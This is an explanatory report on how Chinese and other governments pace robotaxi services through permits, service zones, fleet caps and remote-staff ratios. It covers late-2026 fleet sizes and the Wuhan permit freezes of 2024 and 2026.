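# How Governments Pace Robotaxis Through Permits, Zones and Fleet Caps

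## What can a robotaxi permit limit?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a limited area. Passengers order one through an app. In late 2026 the best-known services are Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Tesla and Amazon's Zoox in the United States, and Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide in China. In most places these companies need a government's permission to carry the public, and that permission usually comes with conditions. Those conditions are one reason people in Shenzhen or San Francisco can hail a driverless car while people in most other cities cannot. The other reasons are the companies' own money, technology and caution, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the conditions.

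Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5, according to The Wire China, a news outlet on Chinese business. Up to Level 2, the human driver stays fully responsible, even if the car steers and brakes for itself. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human has to remain available to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human to take over. A Level 5 system would do all the driving on all roads and in all conditions.

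A robotaxi's operating domain is the set of roads, hours, speeds and weather for which a company has built its system, or in which a government allows it to work. A government can allow a smaller domain than the system was built for, but it cannot usefully allow a larger one.

Level 4 cars still have staff who supervise or assist them. A safety operator sits in the car, watches the system and can stop it or take control. On a WeRide bus line in Luohu, a district of Shenzhen, the operator behind the wheel has to take over in heavy traffic, and he doubts that the bus could run commercially within the next five to ten years. A remote assistant advises or directs a car when it is stuck. In some Chinese districts, remote staff can also take over, according to The Wire China. A remote assistant can look after several cars, but a safety operator looks after only one, so a robotaxi with an operator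 aboard saves nothing on wages compared with an ordinary taxi.

### What each limit controls

The most basic condition is who may operate. A government can license companies one at a time or exclude a whole class of them, as the United States did when it banned Chinese driving software and hardware on national-security grounds. These choices determine how many companies compete and where they come from. Once licensed, a company can grow as fast as its other permit conditions allow.

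Many authorities then allow companies to move towards full service in steps. A stage gate is a condition, such as miles driven, that a company must meet before it may move to the next step. It fixes the order of the steps and the minimum evidence for each, but not how fast a company completes them, and a rich company can collect its miles sooner by running more test cars. In a simple example from Dubai, Apollo Go received a permit in January 2026 to test without a safety operator and launched commercially later in the year, according to Dubai Media Office (2026), the emirate's press office. The name of a step can mislead. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, announces Spain's first national "operating" licence for Level 4 passenger cars, but later states that the licence authorises testing and that the company has only begun to map the Madrid area.

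A permit can also specify whether the human supervisor must be in the driver's seat, in the passenger seat or outside the car. Beijing went through several of these arrangements in turn. The rule determines who can intervene and how fast, and it largely determines the labour cost of each ride. It does not limit the number of cars or the streets they use.

The service zone is the mapped area in which a permit allows driverless trips. Its shape can matter as much as its size. Pony.ai used to run two separate zones in Guangzhou, one in the centre and one in the outlying Nansha district, and passengers could not ride between them. Under an April 2026 permit, the company has joined them into a single zone of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (Pony AI, 2026). A zone alone does not limit how many cars the company runs inside it.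 Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 900 Waymo cars on about 310 square kilometres of Los Angeles, and more than 500 on about 900 square kilometres of Phoenix. On those figures, Los Angeles has about five times as many Waymo cars per square kilometre.

Limits on hours, speed and weather control the conditions of each trip. A low speed limit keeps cars off motorways, which often rules out trips to the airport. A night-only permit keeps cars away from crowds, but they also miss the busiest hours for fares. Weather limits are meant for cases like one in April 2026, when a driverless car in Texas drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of these limits restricts how many cars may operate when the conditions are met.

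A permit can cap the number of driverless cars a company or a place may have. This roughly limits both the risk to the public and the competition with human drivers, but a company can still increase the number of rides each car provides. WeRide reports that its robotaxis in China completed an average of 21 orders a day in the third quarter of 2026, and that the busiest car completed 33 in one day. If the whole fleet reached that rate, rides would rise by more than half with no new cars.

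A company without permission to charge fares must cover the full cost of every ride itself. A company with a lot of money can do this for years, so withholding permission slows a small company more than a large one. Either can still test and map freely. Whether a company that charges fares can set its own prices depends on the place. Prices can be very low. A twenty-minute Pony.ai ride in Shenzhen can cost 13 yuan ($1.86).

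Some authorities limit the number of cars per remote assistant. If the limit is three, a company with 3,000 cars on the road needs 1,000 assistants on shift; if it is thirty, the company needs 100. The rule doesn't cap the total fleet size, so a company can add cars as long as it can hire enough assistants. The rule also affects how much help is available in a common-mode failure, when one fault stops or misdirects many cars and they all need attention at once.

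Finally, an authority can suspend a permit. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by the bike-sharing company Hello ran over two pedestrians at a crosswalk in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, a few weeks into a trial there. The authorities suspended Hello's operations in the city. A suspension takes existing cars off the road, but robotaxis from other companies and in other cities can keep running. Under a permit freeze, the authority issues no new permits, but existing ones may continue.

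### Law, permit or the company's own choice

A limit written in law binds every company the law covers, and a city official cannot waive it for a company they favor. The American ban on Chinese driving systems is one example. Changing it takes a new rule, and making one tends to be slow and public.

A limit in a single permit applies to one company, and often to one area and one model of car. WeRide's Spanish licence, for instance, covers its GXR vehicle. Permits are quick to adjust because the authority can loosen a limit at the next renewal without new legislation. They are also harder to study, since outsiders may never see the wording and two companies in the same city can be working under different terms.

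To someone on the street, a company's own decision to go slowly looks the same as either of these. Pony.ai had a financial reason to keep its fleet small, even without a regulator's limit. Its chief financial officer told The Wire China that earlier models cost more than a million yuan each, and that "the more cars we deployed, the more money we'd lose". Waymo's current plans also depend on money. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company plans to spend part of the $5 billion it had just borrowed on growing from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and notes that more cars will need more remote staff.

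Texas is perhaps the clearest example of a place where a company can grow at its own speed. The state lets Tesla keep its own list of driverless cars, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, and on 26 November the company added 285 Cybercabs, two-seaters with no pedals or steering wheel. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that in early December Cybercabs were carrying passengers only in Austin and Dallas, and that Tesla had announced they would start in Miami on the 10th.

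In other cases, it is harder to tell whether permits limited an expansion. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 Waymo was adding that area to its service within a week, in Los Angeles, San Diego, the San Francisco Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando. Three of those places are in California, where two state agencies issue permits. An announcement like this doesn't show whether the company had been waiting for official approval or for its own engineers.

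So a limit alone is little evidence of what sets the pace. A cap of 500 cars makes no difference to a company that can afford only 100. If a cap rises and the fleet doesn't grow, the cap wasn't what limited it. In Guangzhou, the two zones became one when the new permit came, which suggests that the old boundary had been holding Pony.ai back.

### Fleet sizes in late 2026

Robotaxi counts come from very different kinds of sources. The Chinese companies publish totals in their filings. Waymo does not give exact figures. The firmest count for Tesla comes from the Texas motor-vehicle register, which IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) summarises as of 17 November. The most recent count for Apollo Go dates back to May 2025, when Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* put it at over 1,000.

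| Company | Robotaxis | Date | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | 19 October 2026 | whole fleet | DiMauro |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | whole fleet | Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | whole fleet, about 600 of them in the Middle East | WeRide |
| Tesla | 1,507 | 17 November 2026 | cars on the Texas register only | IT之家 |
| Apollo Go | over 1,000 | May 2025 | driverless cars worldwide | Shanghai Metals Market |
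| Zoox | no current count | – | – | – |

The Tesla figure is already out of date. By 29 November the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, up from 773 twelve days earlier. Adding the 734 Model Ys on the earlier list gives roughly 1,840 cars. But registered cars are not necessarily in service, and Hale notes that riders had logged only 518 of those Cybercabs. Waymo had 1,321 cars on the same register in mid-November, while the September estimates that Herger relays total about 500 across Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Growth between September and November explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

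Apollo Go has almost certainly grown as well. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that it covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and it also doubled its fleet in Dubai. With exactly 1,000 cars, each would have had to average about 370 kilometres a day, which is heavy use for a city taxi. WeRide also advertises a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100, but that total includes vehicles other than robotaxis, so it is not comparable with Waymo's 4,000.

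Both Chinese companies with recent fleet counts have more than doubled their fleets in under a year. *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* (Wang, 2026) reported 1,159 cars for Pony.ai and 1,023 for WeRide in early February.

### Three purposes and their signs

A government may pace robotaxi fleets to learn how safe they are. Officials allow a few cars, count accidents relative to exposure (the amount of driving, usually in miles or kilometres), and use the result to decide the next step. A good record should lead them to loosen the limits, and a bad one should stop them from doing so. If limits loosen on a fixed schedule regardless of the accident figures, officials are either not learning or not acting on what they learn. Learning also requires a common measure, which the companies do not volunteer. WeRide advertises years of safe operation, while Pony.ai and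 Baidu advertise kilometres.

Another purpose is to protect drivers' jobs. China has nearly 1.4 million cabs and more than 7 million ride-hailing drivers. If governments set limits mainly to protect these jobs, they would tighten them when drivers lose income or protest, even if the accident record has not changed. Something similar happened in Wuhan in 2024, when Baidu undercut human drivers on price, the drivers objected, and the city government reduced its support.

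Governments may also want to build an industry. One sign is a growth target that officials publish before the safety results are in. Shanghai announced in January 2026 that it wants more than 6 million passenger trips in Level 4 vehicles in 2027, along with about 2,000 square kilometres of open testing area, Wang reports. Officials who cared only about safety would have little reason to set the number of trips in advance. The safety operator on the Luohu bus said the purpose of the service is "to showcase Luohu as a tech hub".

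One office can have several of these purposes, and a single act can serve more than one. The suspension in Zhuzhou protected pedestrians. It may also have protected the reputation of the stronger Chinese companies, which Yang Yongping of the research firm EqualOcean expects to gain as cities become choosier about their partners. Cases where the purposes would lead to different decisions therefore reveal the most about an office's purposes, such as when robotaxis rarely crash but taxi drivers are angry, or when a local company keeps its permit despite a poor record.

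## How did Chinese cities stage the rollout?

Chinese cities generally take a robotaxi company through four steps. Nanjing's draft rules, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*, define all four. In a road test, the company tries out its driving system on public roads the city has chosen. In a demonstration, the cars carry people or goods on such roads as a trial. A commercial pilot, or paid demonstration, adds fares. In commercial operation, cars that have passed their tests and meet taxi or freight rules run as an ordinary business, though still only on certain roads.

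Cities decide where the safety operator sits separately from whether a company can charge fares, so a company can be at two stages of the rollout at once. In spring 2022, Baidu had permission in Beijing to charge fares in cars with an operator at the wheel, but it gave free rides in its first cars with no one in the driver's seat.

Many cars reach the first step, road testing, but few are allowed to drive with nobody aboard. Xinhua's *Beijing Plans to Vastly Expand Autonomous Driving Test Area* (2024) put the number of test licences nationwide at 16,000 by the end of August 2024, with about 32,000 kilometres of roads open for testing. 深圳市交通运输局's *《深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）》的编制说明*, an explanatory note by Shenzhen's transport bureau, gives figures for cars with nobody aboard of just over 710 licences and about 9,800 kilometres by 2024. If the two counts are comparable, fewer than one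 licence in twenty allowed a car to drive empty.

### What the ministries set

In 2021, China's ministries of industry, public security and transport jointly issued national trial rules for road tests and demonstrations. Cities then wrote their own versions. The three counterpart departments in Shanghai issued theirs that October (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法*, 2021). Under the national rules, each city chooses the roads, admits the companies and decides how many cars each company may run. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, consider national legislation premature and expect local pilots to provide the experience needed for it.

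In November 2023 the same three ministries and the housing ministry opened a separate route for cars ready for mass production. 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) explain in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that a carmaker and the company that will run the cars apply together. The ministries choose Level 3 and Level 4 models, approve them as products, and then let them drive in limited areas with a safety operator in the driver's seat. This national route was more cautious than Beijing's city permits, under which Baidu and Pony.ai had by then been carrying passengers for seven months with nobody else aboard.

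A few days later, the Chinese Ministry of Transport added its own *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), dated 21 November and published on 5 December. They require "conditionally" and "highly" autonomous taxis to carry one safety operator. "Fully autonomous" taxis may rely on remote assistants instead, but only in designated areas, with the city government's approval, and at a ratio of assistants to cars of "no less than 1:3". Each assistant may therefore look after at most three cars, which is also the reading in MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023). The ministry also expects these assistants to be able to take control of a car in an emergency.

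Read literally, the guideline forbids robotaxis without staff on board. It takes its categories from a national standard in which "highly autonomous" means Level 4, which includes robotaxis, and "fully autonomous" means Level 5. Cities have not applied it that way, possibly because it defines autonomous vehicles as ones that the industry authorities have approved as products, which may exclude cars on test and demonstration permits. The guideline's status is also weak, as its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had seen no final version by October 2025. Local authorities may set stricter safety requirements than the ministry's, but no clause in the guideline lets them set looser ones.

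The ministry also requires cars to send key operating information to the company and the local regulator in real time, and to keep records of at least the 90 seconds before any accident. Each province reports to the ministry once a year. If officials collect this data the same way everywhere, it could give them a common measure of safety, which the companies' advertising lacks.

Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that the industry ministry introduced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August 2026. Carmakers will have to run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials, and keep managing risks after the cars are in use. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

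Until then, much of the rollout depends on the cities' own rules, though the ministries can still interrupt the whole process. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported that in April 2026 three ministries ordered local authorities to inspect their own testing programmes in light of "recent safety events". China stopped issuing permits in both 2024 and 2026.

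### Beijing moves the operator out of the car

Beijing opened its demonstration zone in September 2020. The part relevant to robotaxis is in Yizhuang, a southern suburb also known as Beijing E-Town. In November 2021, Baidu and Pony.ai received permission to charge fares in the city. Over the next year and a half, the zone's head office removed the operator from the car in three stages.

Beijing issued the first permits in April 2022. They allowed 14 cars to operate within 60 square kilometres, with the driver's seat empty and a supervisor in the front passenger seat, according to Fan (2022), in *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits*. Baidu's cars ran from 10 am to 4 pm, avoiding both rush hours. The broadcaster CCTV called this "pilot commercial operation" in *China green-lights self-driving passenger vehicles in Beijing*, although Baidu was not charging for the rides.

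Kong Lei, the director of the zone's office, told CCTV that to get in, a company had to show its mileage in tests with a person at the wheel, its number of orders, user feedback, and how much people used its app. CCTV reported no thresholds. Orders and app use measure whether a company can run a taxi service, but a company with a mediocre driving system can score well on both if the operator at the wheel keeps correcting it. CCTV also listed safety among the new entry requirements but didn't explain how officials measured it. The city was considering giving companies penalty points when their cars broke traffic rules, much as police do with human drivers.

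In November 2022, the supervisor moved to the back seat. Fan (2022) reported in *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis* that each company could run up to 10 such cars, still within the 60 square kilometres. From the back seat, the supervisor can watch the road and talk to the passengers but cannot easily grab the wheel.

The next stage removed the supervisor from the car. Baidu and Pony.ai each tested 10 empty cars in Yizhuang for three months, at junctions and on narrow roads, in rain, snow and sandstorms. In April 2023 they received the first permits to carry passengers with nobody else in the car, again with 10 cars each and on 60 square kilometres. Beijing E-Town (2023) described the tests as "safe and stable" but published no count of crashes or of interventions by remote staff.

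In twelve months, the number of cars went from 14 to 20 and the area did not change. Beijing loosened the operator requirement while keeping the fleet size and area nearly constant, which would help officials see the effect of removing the operator. It also limited the harm if something went wrong. It is harder to tell whether the results determined the timing. The city named the kinds of evidence it wanted before the first stage, but the announcements of the later stages give no figures that an outsider could check against a standard.

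In April 2022 Wei Dong, a vice-president of Baidu's driving unit, expected cars with no safety driver aboard to be on the road within six months. In August, Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu permits to run such cars and charge for rides. Beijing did not follow until April 2023. Its roads may be harder to drive on, but the eight-month gap suggests that the permit held Baidu back in Beijing more than the technology did.

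### From 60 to 3,000 square kilometres

The zone grew once the first driverless cars were carrying passengers. In April 2023 the zone's head office planned to add 100 square kilometres to the original 60 that year and eventually reach 500, with a link to Daxing airport. By October 2024 the city had fitted out 600 square kilometres, ten times the original area. Wang Lei, then head of the zone's office, announced an extension to about 3,000 square kilometres between the fourth and sixth ring roads, more than double the size of Beijing's six urban districts.

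The city has built or plans to build what it calls intelligent infrastructure in these areas, but robotaxis may not necessarily pick up passengers in all of them. The vehicle totals are also broad, because they include street sweepers, patrol vehicles and delivery vans. In October 2024 the zone had issued road-test permits to 33 companies for nearly 900 vehicles, which had driven over 32 million kilometres. Two years later the total was more than 1,500 vehicles and 70 million kilometres, according to *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Between the two dates, each vehicle averaged roughly 40 kilometres a day, far less than a busy taxi would drive. Given the mix of vehicles, the growth from 900 to 1,500 may be a poor measure of robotaxi growth.

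The zone's head office published the plan for 500 square kilometres together with the news of the first permits for empty cars, before those cars had any record with passengers. Beijing was careful with the cars but was building the roads ahead of the evidence. Officials who have paid for 600 square kilometres of equipment have a reason to want cars on those roads, although building early does not force a city to open them early.

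### Beijing's 2025 regulation

Beijing's legislature gave the system a firmer legal basis with 北京市人民代表大会常务委员会's *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), a regulation on autonomous vehicles that took effect on 1 April 2025. A company still has to complete road tests and then a demonstration before it can apply for a safety assessment. For the assessment, the city convenes experts or relies on an approved testing laboratory. If the cars pass, the company can get licence plates for them and apply for a "road-application pilot". The pilot requires an operating plan that specifies the area, routes, number of vehicles and emergency measures.

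The city's economy and information technology department handles everything up to and including the assessment, and the transport department handles the pilot. The economy department therefore leads the decision on whether the cars are safe enough, although police and transport officials take part. It is also responsible for promoting the industry.

The regulation also provides for a fleet cap. The transport department, with the police and other departments, opens each use of driverless vehicles in stages and by area, and decides the total number of vehicles allowed for that use. The regulation bases this number on how much traffic the roads can bear and other local conditions, but doesn't specify a figure. A cap set on this basis would slow a company regardless of its safety record.

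Every year the same departments must review the programme and publish a report, and the city can use the findings to change which roads are open. The regulation requires the report to cover how the measures are going, whether the open roads suit the state of the technology and the industry, and the effects on traffic flow, on how people travel, and on the car industry. It does not require the report to cover accidents, though the departments can add topics. Police investigate crashes separately, and companies must hand over evidence and, on request, an analysis. If the city had planned to pace its fleet by safety results, it would probably have required them in the annual report.

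The fines are low compared with the price of a robotaxi. A company that runs a pilot without permission loses its illegal income and may be fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, while Pony.ai's earlier cars cost more than a million yuan each. Large companies presumably comply to avoid losing their permits.

### Shanghai: open roads and few taxis

Shanghai opened roads much faster than it licensed taxis. By the end of 2025 it had 5,239 kilometres of test roads across about a third of the city's area, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). Nearly all of Pudong, the large district east of the river, was open, except for some roads in the Lujiazui financial quarter. The city's map also marks high-risk zones where officials can adjust access as conditions change.

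Shanghai has three main kinds of licence: one for road tests, one for taxi services with a safety operator aboard, and one for fully commercial taxi services. In 2025 it issued licences of all kinds to 932 vehicles from 41 companies. Only 192 of those vehicles, from 13 companies, had licences for demonstration operation, which the city first issued in July 2025. The other vehicles, about four in five, were still only testing.

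Those 192 vehicles completed about 556,000 orders, or 2,900 each. If all of them had started in late July, each would have completed around 18 orders a day, close to the average of 21 that WeRide reports for its Chinese robotaxis a year later. Most of the vehicles probably started later, so those that were running must have been busy. Evidently, low demand did not keep the number at 192. The Shanghai government does not say whether it refused companies or whether few applied.

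### Shenzhen: a law ahead of its permits

Shenzhen passed China's first local regulation on driverless cars in June 2022, but the rules initially restricted robotaxis. Level 3 and Level 4 cars still needed a driver, China Daily's *Shenzhen eliminates human controls requirement for fully automated vehicles* reported. Only fully autonomous cars could go without one, and only on roads the traffic police had selected.

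Shenzhen's revised rules, in force since 1 July 2026, no longer require Level 4 cars to have a driver. They restrict driverless cars to areas and roads that the traffic police have designated (深圳市人民政府, 2026). Level 4 cars must also keep manual controls unless they are of a special type or for a special use, so a car without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab, would have to qualify for the exception. If a Level 4 car causes damage while driving itself, its owner or manager pays and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

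The revision also lets the city "explore" opening all its roads to tests and demonstrations, and running commercial pilots. Many people online took this to mean that robotaxis would be everywhere from July. *深圳将全域开放无人驾驶？* (2026), published by the national rumour-countering platform 中国互联网联合辟谣平台, corrected this reading. An official of the local industry association told the platform's reporter that the clause authorised a step-by-step approach, and that the city had no policy on commercial pilots yet.

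Yet people in Shenzhen can already pay for a Pony.ai ride, probably because districts have been making their own rules. For example, the Longhua district government's draft *深圳市龙华区智能网联汽车商业化运营试点管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）* provides for paid pilots with or without a person in the driver's seat. The district's industry bureau leads the group that decides on applications. A company can therefore earn money in some districts of a city that has no commercial policy.

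深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, draft rules from October 2025, sets out Shenzhen's steps. The city issued the final rules in June 2026, according to the Shenzhen government's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.18, 2026)* (2026), but the numbers here are from the draft. A car must drive 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the intended roads before it may carry people there. Applicants need 30,000 kilometres of automated driving before tests with an empty driver's seat, and another 10,000 kilometres of driverless testing before a demonstration with an empty driver's seat. The cars must not have broken traffic rules or been mainly to blame for a crash during any of this driving.

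The wording does not make clear whether each car must cover these distances or the whole batch can cover them together. One car driving 200 kilometres a day would need five months to cover 30,000 kilometres, while ten such cars together would need about two weeks. Apollo Go's fleet, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, covers that distance roughly every two hours. Mileage requirements of this size can keep out a newcomer with a few prototypes but hardly delay an established company.

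The cap on the first batch is more restrictive. A company's first application for driverless passenger cars may cover at most 10, up from five under the old rules, according to Gasgoo's *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (2025). The limit for cargo vehicles is 20, because the city wants companies to start with goods. After 1,000 kilometres with a clean record, the company can ask for more cars. Ten cars could cover that distance together in a day, so the city's control comes mostly from its discretion over the request. The company must also explain why it needs the extra vehicles, and officials can add conditions such as a minimum average distance between human takeovers.

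Shenzhen also sorts its roads into four grades by how complicated the traffic is. A company has to start on the simplest roads and qualify for each further grade in order. A third party checks the application, experts review the documents and the car, and a joint group of city departments decides. The group can move a company back down if it finds safety problems. Beijing designated one area and changed who sat in the car, while Shenzhen's grades tie permission to the difficulty of the road, which is closer to what makes driving dangerous.

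Shenzhen's draft sets stricter staffing rules than the transport ministry's guideline. It requires every car in a driverless test or demonstration to have its own safety operator, even if that person is outside the car, so companies save no wages by moving the operator out of the driver's seat.

In its explanatory note, the transport bureau gives competition between cities as the reason for the changes. It describes fully empty cars as a focus of that technological competition, observes that Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan are moving towards them, and hopes to draw companies to Shenzhen. One change softens the accident rule, under which any crash for which the test car bore some responsibility used to count against an application. Now only crashes for which it bears at least the main responsibility count. The bureau cites no crash figures to support this change, though it may still be sensible,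 since a car that drives enough kilometres will eventually share the blame for a minor crash.

### Guangzhou and Wuhan

Guangzhou began its rollout district by district. According to the broadcaster BBRTV, Pony.ai received a permit for fully driverless service in April 2023, the same month as in Beijing, and later got a newer Toyota model approved for Nansha. The April 2026 permit then joined its two zones. In October, XPeng, a local carmaker, received approval for citywide Level 4 demonstration operations (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*).

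XPeng is starting with a more limited service than the city allows, because of either caution or its budget. At first only people with an invitation code can ride, and the company plans to widen its service area gradually. It intends to collect data on how much the cars are used, how well it dispatches them and what each ride costs.

Guangzhou and Shenzhen are among six cities in the region that began recognising each other's test results in January 2026. Beijing's regulation allows officials to simplify their checks for a company that has tested elsewhere. These arrangements spare companies from repeating the early steps in every city, but a stricter city may also end up relying partly on a more lenient city's judgement.

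Wuhan took the most direct route to paid driverless rides. In August 2022 it gave Baidu a permit to charge for rides with no staff in the car, when Beijing still required a supervisor in the front passenger seat. Baidu's Wuhan fleet is usually put at over 500 cars by mid-2024, a figure that comes from press accounts rather than a permit limit. That is about 25 times the 20 cars that Beijing had allowed two companies combined to run without staff on board in April 2023, though some of the difference reflects the more than one year between those dates. Still, Baidu is based in Beijing but built its best-known fleet more than a thousand kilometres away in Wuhan, which had let it charge for rides without staff on board from the start.

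### The cities side by side

The numbers below cover different things. Some are caps, some are counts of licences, and the areas are not all service zones.

| City | Tool | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Supervisor in front passenger seat | 14 cars on 60 km² | April 2022 | Fan |
| Beijing | Supervisor in back seat | up to 10 cars per company on 60 km² | November 2022 | Fan |
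| Beijing | Nobody aboard but passengers | 10 cars per company on 60 km² | April 2023 | Beijing E-Town |
| Beijing | Area with roadside equipment | 600 km², about 3,000 planned | October 2024 | Xinhua |
| Beijing | Cap on vehicles for each use | no figure in the regulation | in force April 2025 | 北京市人民代表大会常务委员会 |
| Shanghai | Licences of all kinds | 932 vehicles, 41 companies | 2025 | Shanghai government |
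| Shanghai | Demonstration operation licences | 192 vehicles, 13 companies | 2025 | Shanghai government |
| Shenzhen | First batch of driverless passenger cars | at most 10 per application | draft, October 2025 | 深圳市交通运输局 |
| Shenzhen | Mileage before driverless tests | 30,000 km | draft, October 2025 | 深圳市交通运输局 |
| Shenzhen | Level 4 cars without a driver | only in areas drawn by traffic police | in force July 2026 | 深圳市人民政府 |
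| Guangzhou | Pony.ai's joined service zone | over 1,000 km² | April 2026 | Pony AI |
| Guangzhou | XPeng's demonstration permit | whole city | October 2026 | Monika |
| Wuhan | Paid rides with nobody else aboard | one company, Baidu | August 2022 | Fan |
| Wuhan | Baidu's fleet | over 500 cars | mid-2024 | press accounts |

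## Why did China stop issuing permits in 2024 and again in 2026?

Both permit freezes followed trouble in Wuhan, where Baidu had built its largest robotaxi fleet. In 2024, taxi drivers there objected to the competition. In 2026, about 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in the road one evening. Most information about the freezes comes from journalists and one policy researcher, who name no official order for either.

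### The drivers' petition of 2024

In mid-2024, Baidu planned to roughly double its Wuhan fleet to 1,000 cars by the end of the year and to break even in the city, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Taxi drivers petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service. A local taxi company wrote in late June that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because their income was falling, and complained that robotaxis were taking jobs from ordinary people. The complaint spread widely on social media, although four taxis is a small share of the company's fleet and the figure comes from an interested party.

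People in Wuhan had also filed more than 300 complaints on a government website, alleging that the robotaxis reacted too slowly to traffic lights. That July, a robotaxi had a minor collision with an electric scooter, but the scooter's rider had run a red light and wasn't seriously hurt. None of this looks serious enough to halt permits.

Officials seem to have changed their attitude to Baidu's critics within months. In May, Baidu said it had reported several cases of misinformation about Apollo Go to the police, and that the police had arrested more than ten suspects. Later that year, officials were holding back the company's approvals.

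Accounts differ on how widely the 2024 freeze applied. Scanlon (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, describes a freeze aimed at Baidu. The authorities reportedly stopped approving the company's new vehicles and its expansion into more cities for several months in the second half of 2024. A Bloomberg story, which ran in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, describes a general freeze that regulators imposed in late 2024 "to calm public sentiment" and lifted in early 2025.

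According to both accounts, Baidu's approvals stopped for several months because of the drivers' anger. It is unclear from them whether other companies could still get permits. A permit granted to Pony.ai or WeRide in those months would suggest that the freeze applied only to Baidu, but neither account mentions one. Other parts of the rollout clearly continued, with Beijing extending its zone and passing its new regulation.

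It is also unclear how much the freeze slowed Baidu in Wuhan. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the fleet there at over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If that figure is right, Baidu met its target for the year despite the freeze. But the May 2025 count of just over 1,000 cars was worldwide, so the digest's figure may be Baidu's target rather than an actual count.

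Scanlon attributes the freeze to the Communist Party's fear of collective action, which makes local governments surprisingly responsive to grievances. Of the three purposes a government may have in pacing robotaxis, protecting jobs best fits the 2024 freeze, since no account of it mentions a worse accident record.

### The outage of 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads. Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more cars, and later accounts range from 80 to over 100. Baidu had at least several hundred cars in Wuhan, so either the fault affected only part of the fleet or many cars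 were off the road at the time.

Police reported no injuries, although other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

How easily passengers got out seems to have depended on where the car stopped and whether they could reach anyone by phone. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger recalls that a message on the screen said staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, was told the network had failed, and opened the door and walked away. Another passenger's emergency-button calls kept cutting off, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

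On 1 April, Baidu's customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders anywhere in Wuhan. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings.

### What is known about the fault

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term broad enough to cover many kinds of fault. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) thought the communication link had probably failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary written a hundred days after the outage, gives the same explanation as fact but cites no source. In this account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping where they are when they cannot safely continue.

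If this is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable for a single car that has lost its link, at least on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping at once block main roads. This would be a common-mode failure, which is hard to predict from individual cars' safety records. Waymo's fleet had similarly blocked roads in San Francisco during a power cut the previous December.

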